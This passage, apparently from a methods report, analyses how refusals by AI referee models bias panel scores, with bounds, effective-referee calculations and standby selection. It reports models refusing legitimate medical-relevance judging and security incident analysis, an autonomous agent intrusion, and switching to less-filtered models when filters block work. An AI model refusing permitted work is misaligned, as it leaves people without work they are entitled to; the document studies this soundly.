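Suppose a referee receives 80 ordinary papers that it would score 7 on average and 20 sensitive ones that it would score 5. The true mean is 6.6. If it refuses ten of the sensitive papers, and the other ten still average 5, the mean of the answered papers is (80 × 7 + 10 × 5) / 90 = 6.78, which is 0.18 too high. The formula gives the same difference. E[RY] is 6.10, so the covariance is 6.10 − 0.9 × 6.6 = 0.16, and 0.16 / 0.9 = 0.18.

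An error of 0.18 points may not matter for one batch, but it could matter if the operator compared this batch with one that had no sensitive papers. Refusing more of the weaker papers makes the batch look better. If the referee refused all 20 sensitive papers, the mean would rise to 7.0.

In this example, the operator can remove the bias by averaging the two subjects separately and weighting each average by that subject's share of all the papers, including the refused ones: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6. This works only because the referee's refusals within the sensitive group were unrelated to quality. Suppose instead that the ten refused papers would have averaged 4 and the ten answered ones averaged 6. The true mean is still 6.6, but the mean of the answered papers is 6.89, and weighting by subject reduces it only to 6.8.

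Verdicts are missing not at random when their absence is related to what they would have been. Statisticians often reserve the term for cases where that relation remains after accounting for everything known about the papers, such as their subject. The distinction matters because an operator can correct for a recorded subject but not for the unknown quality of a refused paper.

### Worst-case bounds

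An operator can calculate worst-case bounds on the mean without assuming anything about the refused papers, by filling every gap with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. In the example, ten scores of 1 give a mean of (610 + 10) / 100 = 6.2, and ten scores of 10 give (610 + 100) / 100 = 7.1. The true mean of 6.6 must lie between them. The distance between the bounds is the share of missing scores multiplied by the range of the scale, here 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

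The table shows how quickly both problems grow as the refusal rate rises, for scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The two middle columns give the bias if the refused papers would have scored one or two points lower than the reviewed ones.

| Share refused | Bias, one point lower | Bias, two points lower | Distance between bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
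| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.50 |

The bounds are often too wide to support a conclusion, because they allow for every refused paper being terrible or every one being perfect. The operator can then calculate how bad the refused papers would have to be to change the result. If the panel's target was a mean of 6.5, the ten refused papers would have to average less than 4 for the true mean to fall short. This is possible, but the refused papers would have to be noticeably worse than the sensitive papers the referee did score, which averaged 5.

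Some researchers fill gaps with a neutral value instead. In *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), committees of models predict which of two options people will prefer. When a committee cannot settle a comparison, the researchers enter a probability of 50% and keep the comparison in the average. They measure error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so each unsettled comparison has an error of 0.25, and a committee can't get a perfect score by settling only the easy ones. The researchers also report how many comparisons each committee settled, and exclude committees that settle fewer than 75%.

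A neutral value is less suitable for estimating a panel's mean score. In the example, filling the ten gaps with the midpoint of 5.5 would give a mean of 6.65. This is very close to the true mean, but only because the refused papers would have averaged 5. The midpoint would have been a poor guess if those papers had been excellent.

### Refusals in *JudgeSense*

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested whether 25 judge models change their decisions when someone rewords the instructions. In one task, the judge had to choose which of two passages about COVID-19, taken from a medical research collection, was more relevant to a query. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of these calls and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%. The other 23 judges refused none, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the same prompts as Sonnet and Opus. Sonnet refused nothing on the other three tasks, which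 covered factual accuracy, the coherence of summaries and preferences between chatbot answers.

Sonnet also returned many answers that the researchers' software could not read. Of 1,000 calls, 583 produced verdicts, 249 were refusals and 168 were malformed answers. A program that counted refusals as formatting errors would have reported a formatting error rate of 41.7%. The actual rate among the calls that Sonnet didn't refuse was 22.4%.

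Bellibatlu and colleagues count a malformed answer as a disagreement between the two wordings, because the model completed an answer, but they exclude refusals from the calculation, because there is no judgement to compare. They decided against treating "refused" as a third verdict because a judge that refused everything would then appear perfectly consistent.

They argue that the remaining gaps are not random, for two reasons. A judge that refuses medical material gives no verdicts on the most sensitive topics, so the answered items no longer represent the whole collection. Rewording a prompt can also change whether the judge answers at all, so a researcher who studies the effect of wording using only items the judge answered under both wordings excludes some of the strongest effects.

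They therefore calculated worst-case bounds for Sonnet's consistency on the medical task, meaning the share of pairs on which it made the same decision under both wordings. They could not determine the outcome for 130 of the 500 pairs. Counting them all as disagreements gives 0.486 (243 agreements), and counting them all as agreements gives 0.746 (373 agreements). Sonnet therefore changed its decision on between about a quarter and about half of the pairs.

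The second argument is strong for a study of wording. It doesn't apply to a panel that uses one fixed prompt, but the first argument applies directly. The researchers have shown that refusals depend on the topic, but not that Sonnet's missing decisions would have differed from the ones it gave.

Their own check suggests that the gaps had little effect on the comparison between the three Anthropic models. They recalculated the effect of rewording on the 187 of 250 medical items that every judge had answered under both wordings. The estimate changed by 0.008 for Haiku, 0.001 for Opus and 0.003 for Sonnet. Haiku's figure is the most informative, because Haiku had answered the items that Sonnet refused, and leaving them out barely changed its result. Those items apparently weren't unusual for Haiku, but Sonnet might still have treated them differently from the rest.

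### Losing a generous or strict referee

Refusals can change a panel's mean score even when the refused papers are no better or worse than the others. Referees use the same scale differently, so the mean depends on which of them answered.

In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report on a conference they organised for papers written mainly by AI. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed all 253 complete submissions, using the same prompt and scoring each paper from 1 to 6. The organisers had refined the instructions on papers from an established machine-learning conference to bring the models' scores closer to those of human reviewers. Even so, the average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Sonnet and 4.23 from Gemini.

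Papers with a mean of at least 4.0 went on to the next stage, and 79 did. Bianchi and colleagues report no refusals, but their averages show what one would have done. If each score is roughly the paper's quality plus the referee's usual generosity, losing one of k referees changes a paper's mean by

(average score of the whole panel − average score of the lost referee) / (k − 1)

The table applies this to a paper that each reviewer would have rated exactly one point above its own average.

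| Missing reviewer | Change in mean | Paper's mean | Reaches 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.18 | yes |
| GPT-5 | +0.44 | 4.62 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.09 | 4.27 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.53 | 3.65 | no |

The same paper passes or fails depending on whether Gemini reviews it. If Gemini had refused only virology papers, virology would have looked like a weak field.

Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. The seven judges in Shu's main test rejected between 10.5% and 52.6% of the same code, although only 19.6% of it was wrong. Losing the strictest judge would remove many votes to reject, most of them mistaken. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on office work, found that stronger judge models generally gave lower scores. It advises against mixing scores from different judges in one ranking. If this pattern is common, sensitive papers could receive inflated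 average scores, because the strongest models are often the ones that refuse to review them.

An operator can reduce the effect by subtracting each referee's average from its scores before combining them. The paper in the table then scores +1.0 whichever referee is missing. The averages must come from papers that all the referees scored. In the earlier example, the referee that refused ten weak papers averaged 6.78 instead of 6.6, so subtracting the higher figure would make its remaining scores 0.18 points too low.

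Subtracting each reviewer's average score corrects for differences in generosity, but it does not make reviewers interchangeable. The correlation between pairs of reviewers at the conference averaged only 0.48, so they also often disagreed about which papers were better.

A full panel isn't always more accurate than one with a missing verdict. On the 79 papers that human experts also scored, GPT-5 differed from the humans by 0.91 points on average and Gemini by 2.73, so a refusal by Gemini might have brought some papers' means closer to the human scores. But the organisers would then have been comparing those papers with others whose means still included Gemini's generous scores.

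### When dropping refusals does little harm

An operator who has dealt with differences in strictness can ignore refusals if they are rare or unrelated to quality. The bias is negligible in both cases, because the formula's share refused is close to zero when refusals are rare, and the answered and refused papers have the same mean when refusals are unrelated to quality.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) used a panel of five judges to compare reports from two kinds of AI team, and only 12 of 2,580 scores were missing. On a scale from 1 to 10, the worst-case bounds on the overall mean, found by setting every missing score to 1 and then to 10, would be only 0.04 points apart.

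Random refusals mostly reduce precision. Losing 10% of the scores this way widens the margin of error by about 5%. But they can also change individual decisions, as the 4–3 votes show, so they matter more for a panel that decides papers one at a time than for one that reports an average.

A small overall share of missing verdicts can also hide a serious gap in one subject. Menezes and colleagues found that Claude had refused a third of the items in their safety category, but those refusals would have looked minor as a share of the whole test. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) count missing scores separately for each judge and measure, then repair, rerun or flag every combination that has any. A panel operator can do the same for each combination of referee and subject, and calculate the bounds for each.

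If the conclusion changes between the bounds, the other referees' scores can help show whether the refused papers are different. Suppose referee A refused 10% of the papers. Referee B scored all of them, giving A's refused papers an average of 5.2 and the rest 6.9. If A's scores would have differed by the same amount, dropping the refused papers raised A's mean by about 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17 points. The operator should then repeat the comparison within each sensitive subject. If B scored A's refused virology papers about the same as the virology papers A answered, weighting by subject is probably enough. If B scored them lower, some bias will remain after weighting.

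This check is weaker when B refused some of the same papers, because the papers that both refused may be the most unusual. It also relies on B's verdicts being a reasonable guide to A's, which the operator can test on papers that both reviewed.

To measure the effect of strictness separately, the operator can take papers that every referee answered, delete one referee's scores and recalculate the result. *Loop-Back Authority* repeated its analysis without each judge in turn. If removing referee A from complete papers changes their mean scores by half a point, a similar shift on the papers A refused is probably due to A's absence and is weak evidence about their quality.

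## Counting the independent referees that remain

When several referees approve a manuscript, their agreement is strong evidence only if they err independently. Suppose half of all submitted papers are sound and each referee judges 90% of papers correctly. After one approval, the chance that the paper is sound is 90%. Three approvals raise it to 99.9% if the referees err independently. If all three always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 90%. The panel therefore loses little information from a refusal if the missing referee would have repeated the others' mistakes, and more if that referee would have caught them.

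### Nine models with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how far mistakes overlap among nine leading models from seven companies. In two of the three main tests, the models judged whether a second statement follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose which of two hypotheses better fits a situation. Each of these tests had 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models picked the better of two answers.

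Kohli also simulated a panel whose members made the same kinds of mistakes as the real models, at the same rates for easy and hard items, but independently of one another.

| Test | Panel's majority | Best single model | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
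| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On the three language tests, the real panel scored 8 to 22 points lower than the simulated one. The real panel's best model matched or beat the panel on all three, counting the panel's 0.2-point lead on MNLI as a tie because it is within the margin of error. Even when all nine models agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent votes. More complex voting methods, such as weighting each model by its accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels.

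An operator can't just use the best model instead of a panel, because finding it requires knowing the correct answers. The best model was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat the average member by 4.5 points. The results are a stronger argument against adding more referees than against having a panel.

Some of the shared errors may also be defensible answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of these were among the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the human labels matched the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

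The best single model was also more accurate than the majority vote on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

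Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, reached a more favourable result, but they measured consistency instead of accuracy. They counted how often a judge changed its preference when two answers swapped places, and how many preferences it would have to change to produce a coherent ranking. A panel of three strong models scored 2% to 7% better than its best member on these measures, and a panel of three weaker ones scored 2% to 15% better. Pooling probably evens out some random variation, but a panel can be consistently wrong. Two of the three strong models were versions of Gemini, so the test provides little evidence about combining models from different companies.

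### The effective number of referees

The effective number of referees is the number of fully independent referees that would carry as much information as the actual panel. Kohli calculates it with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of referees and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. To estimate ρ, an operator takes papers whose correct verdicts are known and marks each referee's verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The operator then correlates the marks for every pair of referees and averages the results. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 to 300 items.

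The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each referee's error has variance σ², the average error of n referees has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent referees has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

On MNLI, ρ was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent referees. On RewardBench, ρ was 0.44 and they were equivalent to 1.99. As a panel grows, its equivalent number of independent referees approaches 1/ρ, so at 0.44 even a hundred models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3.

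Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number describes how much independent information a panel has, not how often it is right. In their results, three leading models worth 1.41 judges reached 93.3% accuracy on RewardBench by majority vote. A panel of eleven that included weaker models was worth 3.83 judges but reached only 91.5%.

### Shared errors among newer judges

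Those three leading models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench items, but their errors correlated at 0.56. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as Hossain and colleagues would expect if the errors were independent. On a set of safety judgements, which is closer to the material that triggers refusals, the correlation was 0.60 and the three models were equivalent to 1.37 independent judges.

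The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07 on RewardBench and 0.17 on the safety collection. The small models were much less accurate on RewardBench, averaging 66%, so they made many errors that a leading model would not. Even so, adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety collection.

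A different design does not guarantee different mistakes either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models" (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider) with three ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models judged essays, dialogues and chatbot answers against written criteria.

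The researchers then took Jev's 84 most confident rating errors, 12 from each of seven collections. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors. Combining the judges into a jury never produced a statistically clear improvement over the best single judge.

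These are the errors most likely to look convincing, so the repetition rates don't apply to errors in general. Human raters also disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors with several ratings. The judges may have applied the written criteria reasonably but differently from the way the raters usually did. Even so, a fourth judge's agreement would have given an operator poor evidence that the first three matched human opinion.

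### What a refusal costs

If models share so many errors, we should test the claim that refusals undermine a panel by removing independent opinions. The table shows the effective number of referees left after random refusals, at three levels of correlation.

| Referees that answer | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.00 | 3.46 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 2.14 | 1.60 |
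| 2 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A panel of nine independent referees would lose a third of its information if three refused. If the correlation between referees were 0.44, the panel would lose only about 6%. Smaller panels are affected more. At the same correlation, a panel of three would lose 13% if one referee refused.

Kohli's results for smaller panels fit this calculation. On MNLI, panels of six drawn from the nine models were worth 2.03 independent votes on average. The best six were worth 2.20, slightly more than all nine. Only 28 of the models' answers, less than 0.1%, were unusable, so the study tested smaller panels but not panels reduced by actual refusals.

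A panel loses more when the referee that refuses is the one whose errors differ most from the others'. Suppose eight of nine referees correlate at 0.5 with one another and the ninth correlates at 0.23 with each of them, so the average correlation is 0.44. If the ninth refuses, the remaining eight count as 1.78 independent referees, fewer than the 1.88 left after three random refusals. If one of the other eight refuses instead, the panel still counts as 1.99.

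Llama 4 Scout was the most distinctive model in Kohli's panel. Removing it from the MNLI results reduced the effective number by 0.13, nearly as much as removing three models at random. Removing DeepSeek-V3 or Mistral Large 3 raised it by 0.02. But removing Scout lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

Some models refuse far more than others on a given subject, so refusals in practice are not random. An operator should therefore calculate ρ for the referees that usually answer on that subject. The effective number also does not measure the bias that arises when refused papers are better or worse than the rest, so a panel's average can be misleading even when its effective number has barely fallen.

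### Substitutes that resemble a sitting referee

Replacing a missing referee restores the number of verdicts but not necessarily the information they provide. Suppose a panel has three referees, each pair's verdicts correlate at 0.3, and one referee refuses. The table shows how many independent referees the panel is equivalent to with different substitutes, all of which correlate at 0.3 with one of the two remaining referees.

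| Third referee | Correlation with the other remaining referee | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Original referee | 0.3 | 1.88 |
| Mildly similar substitute | 0.44 | 1.77 |
| Very similar substitute | 0.8 | 1.55 |
| Second copy of the remaining referee | 1.0 | 1.45 |
| None | – | 1.54 |

The very similar substitute adds almost nothing to the two existing referees. Above a correlation of about 0.83, the panel would do better by this measure without a substitute, because the two similar referees have two-thirds of the weight in the average. In a majority vote, they also outvote the third whenever they agree.

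It is less certain that a model from the same company is this similar. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company correlated at about 0.44 on MNLI and pairs from different companies at 0.39. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on RewardBench, with 0.40 among three Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different providers.

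Other studies disagree about the size of the family effect. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a clear effect among 17 models that answer questions about images, with correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. But in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) could not rule out a family effect of zero after adjusting for the models' ability and the type of task.

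A correlation of 0.8 is more typical of two answers from one model than of answers from different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared errors in rough numerical estimates across four datasets. The errors correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same small model, and at 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. There was no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and other pairs.

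The worst substitute is a model already on the panel, as Claude Opus 4.8 may be when Claude Fable 5 falls back to it. For any other substitute, the company's name is a poor guide to independence. The operator would learn more by comparing the substitute's errors with those of the remaining referees on papers with known answers.

### Whether models that refuse together also err together

No published study appears to have measured whether models that refuse the same items also make the same errors on the items they answer. If these models do share errors, refusals would tend to remove referees that largely duplicate one another, so the panel would lose less information than if the same number of independent referees had refused.

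Some studies have measured only how often models refuse the same prompts. In *FalseReject* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten and Claude Fable 5 refused three, with no overlap. Two models from the same company can therefore refuse different material, although 13 refusals are too few to estimate how often their refusals would overlap.

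*Who Flips?* (2026) compared refusals with errors, but only within each model. Researchers asked seven models to argue for wrong answers and checked whether they refused more often on questions they had themselves answered correctly. Five did, but the difference was less than 6.2 percentage points for every model. Refusing to defend a false answer is also different from refusing to review a virology paper, so the result at most hints that refusals and errors are only loosely related.

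The studies of shared errors can't fill this gap, because a refused item has no verdict to mark as right or wrong. Hossain and colleagues calculated correlations only on items that every judge had answered. For their ten open-weight judges, that left 635 of the 800 items in the safety collection, though some verdicts were missing because of tied scores. If the judges' errors were more alike on the other 165 items, the effective number would be too high.

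A direct test would need verdicts on the papers that models refuse to review. Researchers could send papers with known errors to the same models twice, once with the usual filters and once through approved access that blocks less. The first run would show which models refuse the same papers, and the second would show whether those models also miss the same errors.

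## Replacing a referee and reporting the result

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, urgently needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by an autonomous agent that had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the security team first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. The team then replaced those models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines.

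With GLM-5.2, the team reconstructed the attack, traced the affected credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data left its systems. GLM-5.2 was clearly usable, but Hugging Face gives no measure of its accuracy, so it may have been better or worse at the task than the models that refused.

Hugging Face did not name those models at first. Eleven days later, its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The names therefore come from the company that sent the requests rather than from press speculation.

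An apparent second case, which emerged in August, is the Hugging Face incident again. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident"), wrote about an article by Talos, Cisco's security research group. His subheading said that Claude had refused to read a fellow agent's code, but the story itself describes the Hugging Face log analysis. Talos' *The safety penalty* retells Hugging Face's experience without naming Claude and reports no separate incident, so citing both cases counts one event twice. Talos also says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. The July disclosure mentions no delay, although the failed attempts must have taken some time.

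Hugging Face advises other security teams to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. A panel operator can do the same.

### Testing the panel on real material

The operator first runs a pilot, sending a sample of the real material to every referee and possible replacement with the same prompt, settings and access path that the review will use. Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* recommends testing representative cases several times and recording the quality, cost, time, consistency and share of usable answers. The operator then sets a minimum standard for each measure. Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked answers. An operator who raises a referee's reasoning setting after the pilot should therefore run the pilot again.

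A random sample may contain too few sensitive papers (about three in 30 if one paper in ten is sensitive), so the operator should sample those separately. The operator should preferably use papers from an earlier round. If the pilot has to use current submissions, the operator should log only whether each request produced a verdict and leave the scores unopened until the review rules are final.

If the pilot shows that one referee refuses 40% of virology papers, it is fairer for the operator to replace that referee for all virology papers than only for the ones it refuses. Replacing it only after refusals would give some virology papers a different panel from others, and a lenient replacement would favour the papers that the original referee refused. Replacing it for the whole subject gives all virology papers the same referees, though comparisons with other subjects would still need a correction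 for strictness. Paper-by-paper replacement makes more sense when refusals are rare or hard to predict.

### Choosing a standby referee

A standby referee is a replacement that the operator names before the review begins. The most accurate model available is not always the best choice, because it may repeat what the remaining referees already provide. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, describe a way to measure this. They take a set of items with known answers, estimate the probability of a correct answer from the panel's combined verdicts, and calculate the average squared error of that estimate. The value of adding judge j to panel S is

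gain = error using S − error using S and j

How much a standby referee adds depends on the remaining panel. Suppose again that half of all papers are sound and that the only remaining referee is right 90% of the time. The expected squared error is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A standby that always gives the same verdict as that referee is also right 90% of the time, but its gain is zero because it adds no new information.

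A standby that is right only 80% of the time but errs independently would agree with the original referee on 74% of papers, and their shared verdict would be right 97% of the time. On the other 26%, the original referee would be right 69% of the time. The expected error would fall by 0.015, to 0.075. The panel's decisions would be no more accurate, because the operator would still follow the original referee when the two disagreed, but the operator would know which quarter of the papers most needed a human reader.

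Zhu and colleagues use the gain to sort judges into overlapping roles. A copy adds almost nothing to the existing panel, a complement helps on all kinds of material, and a specialist helps mainly on one kind. They add the judge with the largest gain, after allowing for cost, and repeat until no remaining judge's gain exceeds a threshold, usually 0.005. They then look for specialists for each kind of material. The rule for sending an item to a specialist can use only information available before the call, such as the paper's subject. The rule should also be able to use a refusal by the original referee, because the operator sees it before calling the standby.

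On LLMBar, a test of whether judges can tell which answer follows its instructions, this method was right 73.3% of the time with an average of 3.5 judges per item, compared with 66.9% for an ordinary panel of all seven judges. On two other collections, the method kept only one judge because the others added too little. However, a panel that called every judge and fitted weights to their answers had a lower squared error in nine of ten comparisons, at two to seven times the cost. The judges were mostly small open-weight models, so the savings may differ for a panel of leading commercial models.

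The gain formula doesn't account for refusals. If a standby's refusals are unrelated to how useful its verdicts would have been, the operator can multiply its gain by the share of papers it answers. The independent standby above has a gain of 0.015, but if it answered only 30% of the papers for which the panel needed it, its gain would be 0.0045, below the threshold. The operator should estimate both the gain and the share answered on the sensitive material, using the panel that remains after the usual refusals, because a standby chosen to fit the full panel may duplicate the remaining referees.

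### Fixing the rules before opening the scores

The next step is to set a quorum, the smallest number of verdicts the panel needs before it can decide. A panel of five might have a quorum of three, but a 2–1 vote could then decide a paper. Requiring three matching votes, however many referees answer, is safer because missing votes could not overturn the result.

This rule sends more papers to a human. Suppose two of the five referees refuse a group of papers and each of the others independently approves a paper with 80% probability. All three would agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of the papers, leaving 48% undecided. Real models would probably agree more often because they share errors, but the operator should still use the pilot to estimate how much human time the rule requires.

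The written rules should also cover how to count refusals, partial verdicts and answers from fallback models, and how often to retry after a technical failure. The operator has to settle these rules before seeing any verdict. Someone who has seen a 2–1 vote in a paper's favour knows that a quorum of three would accept it and a quorum of four would leave it undecided. Even a well-meaning operator could then find reasons to prefer the rule that gives the expected answer. Sending a dated copy of the rules to a colleague makes later changes easy to detect.

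The operator should then freeze as much of the panel as possible. A dated version name fixes a hosted model but not the filter. Downloaded weights do not change, but the operator needs to record which build the panel used. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face ran a quantised build of GLM-5.2, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A team using the full version might get different answers under the same model name.

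Papers that remain undecided go to a human expert, who should read each paper before seeing the AI referees' votes so that the votes do not influence the first assessment. Reserving the expert's time in advance helps reduce delays. Talos warns that waiting for a person during a live attack gives the attacker time to continue. A conference panel has less at stake, but a delay could still make it miss its deadline.

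### What each replacement costs

The table compares the main options.

| Replacement | Quality | Independence | Privacy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted open-weight model | may be weaker than the original | a new model, but it may share the others' errors | material stays in-house | slow to set up, then fast |
| Another provider's model | varies by subject | same uncertainty | another company receives the material | fast if the account is ready |
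| Trusted access at the same provider | similar model, possibly tuned for the task | much the same as the original referee | provider also learns who is asking and why | application needed in advance |
| Same referee, hazardous detail removed | cannot assess the missing parts | same referee | provider receives less sensitive material | someone must prepare each paper |
| Human expert | can assess everything, but experts differ | likely to catch some errors the models share | needs a confidentiality agreement | slowest for each paper |

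A self-hosted model has the clearest privacy advantage, and no provider filter can interrupt it. However, Talos notes that buying suitable processors can take months and that few security teams have the specialists to run them. A managed service is a compromise, in which a company such as Baseten or Together AI runs a model the customer has chosen. Talos says dedicated capacity without the provider's filters is often scarce, and shared capacity can bring back both the filters and the privacy problem.

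Open-weight models can refuse too. Talos lists Kimi K3 among models with far fewer restrictions than Western ones, but its predecessor Kimi K2.6 refused almost every protein-design request in *RefusalBench*. A model that accepts attack logs may refuse virology papers, so a self-hosted standby needs the same pilot as any other referee.

Another provider's model is usually the quickest replacement. Talos describes a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends those requests to a second model. The two models may interpret the same prompt differently, so a panel's standby needs its own correction for strictness, which the operator can estimate from papers that both models scored in the pilot. The operator also needs permission to share the material with the second provider, since authors who agreed to one provider may not have agreed to another.

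### Trusted-access programmes

Some providers relax their filters for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, OpenAI announced it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses legitimate security work less often.

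At that time, individuals could apply through ChatGPT and companies through OpenAI's sales staff, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber*. The most permissive access went first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. On OpenAI's application form for companies, applicants identify their organisation, name a contact and describe their professional use. They also accept extra terms that become part of their contract.

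Hugging Face joined this programme only after the attack. It had already begun its analysis with GLM-5.2 when OpenAI (2026) announced its admission on 21 July and encouraged other defenders to apply. A panel operator should apply before the review starts. The programme covers cybersecurity, so membership would not help with a virology manuscript. A specially tuned version such as GPT-5.4-Cyber is also a different model from the standard one, so if it reviews only the papers that the standard version refused, the operator has to treat it as a substitute.

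Anthropic's published policy for Fable 5 offers less. It describes "high-risk dual use" work, such as developing an exploit or gaining higher privileges on a system, as a normal part of security professionals' jobs, but Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block this work until the company has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. An operator therefore cannot count on getting such work past Fable 5's filters by proving a legitimate purpose.

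The Hugging Face case revived a dispute about whether these restrictions are too tight. In CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, the technology consultant Lukasz Olejnik argues that they put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use capable models that lack them. The financial analyst Shrenik Kothari accepts that the restrictions push customers towards competitors but opposes removing them. He would instead vary access by customer, roughly as a trusted-access programme does. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

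Trusted access lets a panel keep the original referee or a closely related model, but the provider still decides who qualifies and can change the terms. An operator who relies on it should name a second standby in case the application fails or the filter still blocks some papers.

### Removing detail or asking a human

Some reviews do not need the hazardous part of a manuscript. A referee that checks the statistics in a virology paper may not need the laboratory protocol, and removing it keeps it from the provider. The verdict then covers only the statistics, and the report has to make that clear. A subject expert should decide what to remove, because a careless cut could remove the error the referee was supposed to find. Every referee should receive the same shortened version, or they will be scoring different papers.

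This would not have helped Hugging Face, whose team needed the models to read the actual attack commands. It is also unsuitable for judging whether a dangerous experiment followed a sound method.

A human expert can read the full manuscript and ask the authors questions. But one expert's opinion is also uncertain, as *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* showed with single physicians, and experts have little time. It is therefore best for experts to review only the papers that the panel cannot decide and a few that it has decided, to check whether its decisions are sound.

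### Planned repeats and attempts to get past a filter

An operator may repeat a request several times to measure how often a referee changes its decision. This is a measurement only if the operator fixes the number of runs in advance, keeps the request identical and records every outcome. The rules also need to specify which run supplies the verdict. If the first run supplies it and the referee refuses in that run, the verdict stays missing even if the second run succeeds.

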